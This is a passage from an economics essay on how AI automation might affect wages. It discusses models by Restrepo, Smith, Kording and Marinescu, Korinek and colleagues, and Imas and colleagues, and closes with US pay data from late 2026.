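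If the accountant and the plumber moved one percent of their time to the zone, they would produce 0.01 there and the AI economy would lose 0.0125, so they stay. If their combined wage were only 0.8, the AI economy would lose 0.008, and they would do better on their own. However, the zone protects only their combined wage. The accountant would prefer to return to the old economy, but he can't do so without a plumber, and the plumber earns twice as much in the AI economy.

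The proof also assumes that people and compute are the only scarce inputs. In the land example, a worker with one unit of land produced 1 before the machines came. Afterwards that land rents for 5, so a worker who left to farm the old way couldn't pay the rent, and the wage can fall to 0.05. Restrepo acknowledges that scarce land or energy breaks the argument. He replies that AI will help expand the supply of both, and that wages and rents together would still rise, as they do in the land example, though people who own no land would not receive the rents.

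Thompson and colleagues point to the same weakness, using rare earth minerals as their example. They add that Restrepo's assumption of constant returns has to hold for people's tastes as well as for production. As people get richer, they spend differently and may have enough of some things, so the value of another unit of compute needn't stay constant as the economy grows.

Thompson and colleagues' most practical objection is that Restrepo compares full automation with a world that has no AI, while today's workers already live with partial automation, and some of them benefit from it. In the two-trade economy, total pay is 1 without AI, 4.95 when AI can do only accounting, and 1.25 when it can do both trades. Pay under full automation is still higher than without AI, as Restrepo proves, but moving from partial to full automation cuts it by about three-quarters. Thompson and colleagues also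 question whether workers would continue to receive their marginal product, since the owners of AI companies might gain enough political power to change how the economy divides its income.

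## Why people might still be paid more, and what the data show

### Comparative advantage

A common reply to forecasts of falling wages is comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by specializing in whatever they are least bad at, even if someone else does everything better. The economist Noah Smith applies it to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 post on his blog Noahpinion. A venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary still employs the secretary, because he can't make deals during the hours he spends typing. AI may likewise do every job better than people, but compute is limited, so it may still make sense to leave some jobs to people, whose work doesn't use any.

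In Smith's example, one gigaflop of compute can provide a doctor's appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor provides one worth $200. The same compute could do $2,000 of electrical engineering, so its owner uses it for that, and the human sees the patient. Smith thinks people in a society that AI had made very rich might happily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment or $300 for a haircut.

The example depends on the engineering staying valuable. Suppose compute becomes so plentiful that another gigaflop earns only $500 in engineering. Owners move compute into medicine, and competition pushes the price of an AI appointment down to $500. That appointment is worth five times as much as a human one, so the human doctor can charge at most $100. If compute outgrows the supply of worthwhile work until a gigaflop earns only $10 elsewhere, she can charge at most $2, even though she may still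 have a comparative advantage in medicine. Barnett's answer to the objection is that comparative advantage explains why people would still have work to do but doesn't keep their wages above any particular level.

Smith denies that abundance could have this effect. He argues that more AI makes society richer, and that a richer society spends more, which raises the value of compute in its best uses. But comparative advantage alone doesn't imply that this value will rise. In Restrepo's economy of accountants and plumbers, each unit of compute is worth the same however many there are, and when machines share a fixed amount of land, each one is worth less as their number grows. The value of compute keeps rising only if technology keeps improving or something that complements compute also becomes more plentiful.

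Restrepo's model also limits which jobs the principle can protect. A large enough AI economy does all its own bottleneck work, so only supplementary jobs can be left entirely to people, and those pay less than the compute-cost ceiling. For Smith's doctor, the ceiling is $400, because AI would need a fifth of a gigaflop to match her $200 appointment, and that much compute earns $400 in engineering. The appointment could bring in $2,000 only if a gigaflop earned at least $10,000 elsewhere.

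Smith's argument holds only if AI is limited by something that people don't also need, a condition many of his readers missed. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they needed urban land and human care, and both became more valuable in other uses once motor vehicles arrived. If energy limits AI, AI's owners could bid up the price until people can't afford fuel or food. Smith thinks chips are a tighter limit because they are hard to make, and the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. He also expects governments to step in, and favors some restriction on data centers to protect the land and energy that people need. With this condition, his argument is compatible with Barnett's, and the two differ mainly over which input will be scarce.

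### Work that customers want a person to do

Patients might also pay $2,000 because they want a human doctor. Alex Imas, the director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, calls this kind of work relational. If the customer is paying for a person, compute can't do the job, so its cost doesn't cap the worker's pay. Restrepo's model excludes this possibility. Strictly speaking, an economy with many such jobs never reaches full automation.

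Trammell, whom Dwarkesh Patel interviewed with Imas about wages and the labor share, doubts that this demand would keep the labor share high. Pay could rise even if he is right. Suppose 100 workers earn 60 of an economy's total income of 100, or 0.6 each. AI then raises total income to 1,000 and takes over all work except relational work.

| Share of income spent on relational work | Total wages | Pay per worker |
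| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 600 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 200 | 2.0 |
| 6% | 60 | 0.6 |
| 2% | 20 | 0.2 |

People would have to spend 60 percent of their income on one another's company and services to keep labor's share of income where it was, but only 6 percent to keep pay where it was.

How much people would spend on human work depends on how readily they accept machine substitutes. As machine-made goods become cheaper, an hour of human attention becomes expensive by comparison. People who are content with an AI therapist or a machine-made pot will spend a shrinking share of their income on the human version, while people who already have all the machine-made goods they want will spend a growing share. Today's tastes are weak evidence of what people will choose, because they formed when machines did most of this work badly or not at all.

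### Physical work and intelligence saturation

Work can also stay valuable because AI depends on it. A better car design is of little use without a factory to build the car. In the Brookings Institution working paper *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) divide the economy into two sectors. The intelligence sector covers work that people can do remotely, and the physical sector covers work that requires physical presence, including surgery and classroom teaching. The intelligence sector may be larger, since 60 percent of workers could work from home at the height of the pandemic.

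They treat the two sectors as complements, so extra intelligence adds less and less unless physical production grows too. They call this intelligence saturation. A simplified version shows how it affects pay. Let

output = 2 × physical work × intelligence work ÷ (physical work + intelligence work)

and suppose that each of 100 people can do one unit of either kind of work.

| Stage | Physical work | Intelligence work | Output | Wage |
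| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 50 people | 50 people | 50 | 0.50 |
| AI takes over intelligence work | 100 people | 900 units of AI | 180 | 1.62 |
| Ten times as much AI | 100 people | 9,000 units of AI | 198 | 1.96 |
| Robots that can replace people | 100 people, 8,900 robots | 9,000 units of AI | 9,000 | 0.50 |

The first 900 units of AI more than triple the wage, because physical work becomes the scarce input. The next 8,100 raise it by only another fifth, and no amount of AI could raise it above 2. Cheap robots then make physical work as plentiful as intelligence, and the wage returns to its old level even though output is 180 times as high. If people and robots also had to share a fixed factor, the wage would fall below that level.

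Kording and Marinescu assume that machines replace people much less easily in physical work than in intelligence work, because robots have improved more slowly than software. Physical capital therefore raises wages in their model, and they recommend investing in it. That advice is sound for equipment that makes a builder more productive, but a robot that does the builder's whole job lowers wages.

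Their full model also covers wages during automation. In the main simulation, the stock of AI stays fixed as it takes over more and more intelligence tasks. Wages rise and then fall, much as in Korinek and Suh's model, with displaced workers crowding into physical jobs. If the stock of AI instead doubles every six months, wages rise throughout automation and level off some time after AI has taken over the whole intelligence sector. In another simulation, AI doubles every two years and virtual products can replace physical ones. Wages rise and then fall during automation, but afterwards they can grow without limit.

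Several of the model's parameters are illustrative, so these are possible paths, not forecasts. They also don't reach full automation, because people can still work in the physical sector.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) make a similar division and attach numbers to it in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a September working paper from the Anthropic Institute. In their scenarios, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of American workers. Tasks are complements, and workers who lose cognitive jobs have to look for other work. They don't assign probabilities to the three scenarios. Except in the first row and the last two, the table compares 2030 with AI to 2030 without it.

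| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the economy's tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

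In the extreme scenario, AI does about half of today's cognitive work, nearly always without a person, and creates no new tasks for people. Cognitive workers earn slightly less in 2030 than in mid-2026. Electricians and nurses' aides earn a third more than they would have without AI, because their work is scarce. The average wage rises, but so many people are out of work that total labor income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI. Nearly all the extra GDP goes to the owners of capital.

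The average wage depends heavily on how fast the economy can add capital. Automation increases the demand for machines, and if they are slow to arrive, their rental price rises and their owners take more of the gain. In the model, each 1 percent rise in that price lowers pay by about two-thirds of a percent. Korinek and colleagues assume that the same 1 percent rise increases the supply of capital by 3 percent. They chose a fairly high number because investors around the world finance computing equipment and builders can install it within a year or two. With other values, the average wage changes as follows.

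| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its rental price | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | −1.6% | −9.2% |
| 3% (main case) | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| 6% | +3.7% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | +5.6% | +30.1% |

In this model, scarce capital alone can turn the average worker's gain into a loss, even though people still do most of the work. A shortage of chips or power stations would therefore hurt workers, whereas in Smith's argument a shortage of compute protects them. The results differ because Smith imagines AI that can do every job, and at that stage, Korinek and Suh found, extra capital no longer raises wages.

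The paper doesn't cover that later stage. It stops at 2030, largely because it leaves out rapid progress in robotics. The large raises for manual workers in the extreme scenario depend on that omission.

### Why pay might fall before employment

In the extreme scenario, many cognitive workers lose their jobs, but a model from Google DeepMind suggests that pay could fall a long way before that happens. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) begins with an economy of fourteen people. Six are good at coding and bad at writing, six are the reverse, and two are bad at both but help others work together. A firm's productivity depends mostly on its weaker skill, so a coder working alone has a productivity of 1.8, while a coder and a writer together have a productivity of 5. The specialists earn 4.15 each and the coordinators 2.41. Anyone who stops working gets 0.25.

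Now firms can also run copies of an AI for 1 each. The AI is what Imas and colleagues call minimal AGI, which is at least as capable as the average person working alone but doesn't beat the best person at every task. The specialists' pay falls to 2.90 and the coordinators' to 1.30. People had earned far more than 0.25 because their skills were scarce, and copies of the AI make those skills less scarce. But everybody keeps working, because the jobs still pay several times what people would get by leaving. Imas concludes that AI's impact will "likely show up in wages before market structure or employment".

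In their account, employment changes later, and perhaps suddenly. Human firms stop growing when the trouble of coordinating more people outweighs the gains from dividing up the work. If AI agents learned to coordinate so well that every added agent raised output per agent, a giant AI firm could drive human firms out of business. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, an essay accompanying the paper, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) emphasize this threshold over further gains in individual skills. They judge that today's agents still coordinate poorly.

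The prediction about pay holds only if wages can fall freely, but employers seldom cut them. Korinek and colleagues tested how much this matters by rerunning their extreme scenario with wages for cognitive work adjusting at different speeds.

| How fast cognitive wages adjust | Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | Unemployment among cognitive workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At once | −42.2% | 2.6% |
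| Half of the gap each year | −11.5% | 17.9% |
| A tenth of the gap each year | +2.8% | 24.0% |

The same technology can therefore appear in the statistics as a collapse in pay or as mass unemployment. Existing employees rarely take a pay cut, but the pay of new hires follows productivity closely. If Imas is right about the order of events, starting salaries would probably fall first.

### American pay in late 2026

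Inflation-adjusted hourly pay in the United States fell 0.7 percent in the year to September (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Real average hourly earnings decreased 0.7 percent*, 2026). It was flat in October, when pay and prices both rose 0.4 percent (EconoTimes, *U.S. Wage Growth Reaches 3.1% as October CPI Rises 0.4%*, 2026). Unemployment fell from 4.5 to 4.0 percent in the year to November, although employers added no net jobs that month (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Employment Situation*, 2026). Wage growth also continued to slow (Gould, *A weakening labor market*).

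Real pay has fallen and unemployment is low, as Imas and colleagues would expect from minimal AGI, but this is weak evidence for their model. Hourly pay in dollars rose by 3.1 percent in the year to October, but prices rose faster. Real pay fell much further, by several percent, during the inflation of 2021–23. The average also covers all jobs, while the theory predicts losses mainly in work that AI can do.

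AI's effect on average pay should still be too small to detect. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected about 14 percent of the economy's tasks and that people used it about a tenth of the time for those tasks, or 1.4 percent of all work. Given the productivity gains they assume, AI would have raised the average wage by only about half a percent since 2024, even if workers had received the entire benefit. Their figures for AI use are deliberately conservative and rest partly on data from late 2025, but even if use were several times higher, its effect would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in pay and prices.

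The labor share is also hard to interpret because it began declining long before modern AI, falling by a little over four percentage points in the four decades after 1980. A further slow decline would therefore provide little evidence about AI's effect. In the substantial scenario, however, the labor share falls by almost as much in four years, which would be difficult to explain without AI.

Pay in the occupations that use AI most is a more direct test. Korinek and colleagues describe the evidence on starting wages in these occupations as mixed, and the effects on the overall labor market as muted so far. They think these findings fit both a technology that will never matter much and the early stages of the extreme scenario, since their three scenarios hardly differ until after 2027. People still do nearly all the work, so current wages can't show what people would earn under full automation.

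The models also imply different warning signs. In Kording and Marinescu's model, automation can't lower wages unless the share of people working in the intelligence sector shrinks. In Imas and colleagues' example, pay falls by 30 percent or more while everyone stays employed.
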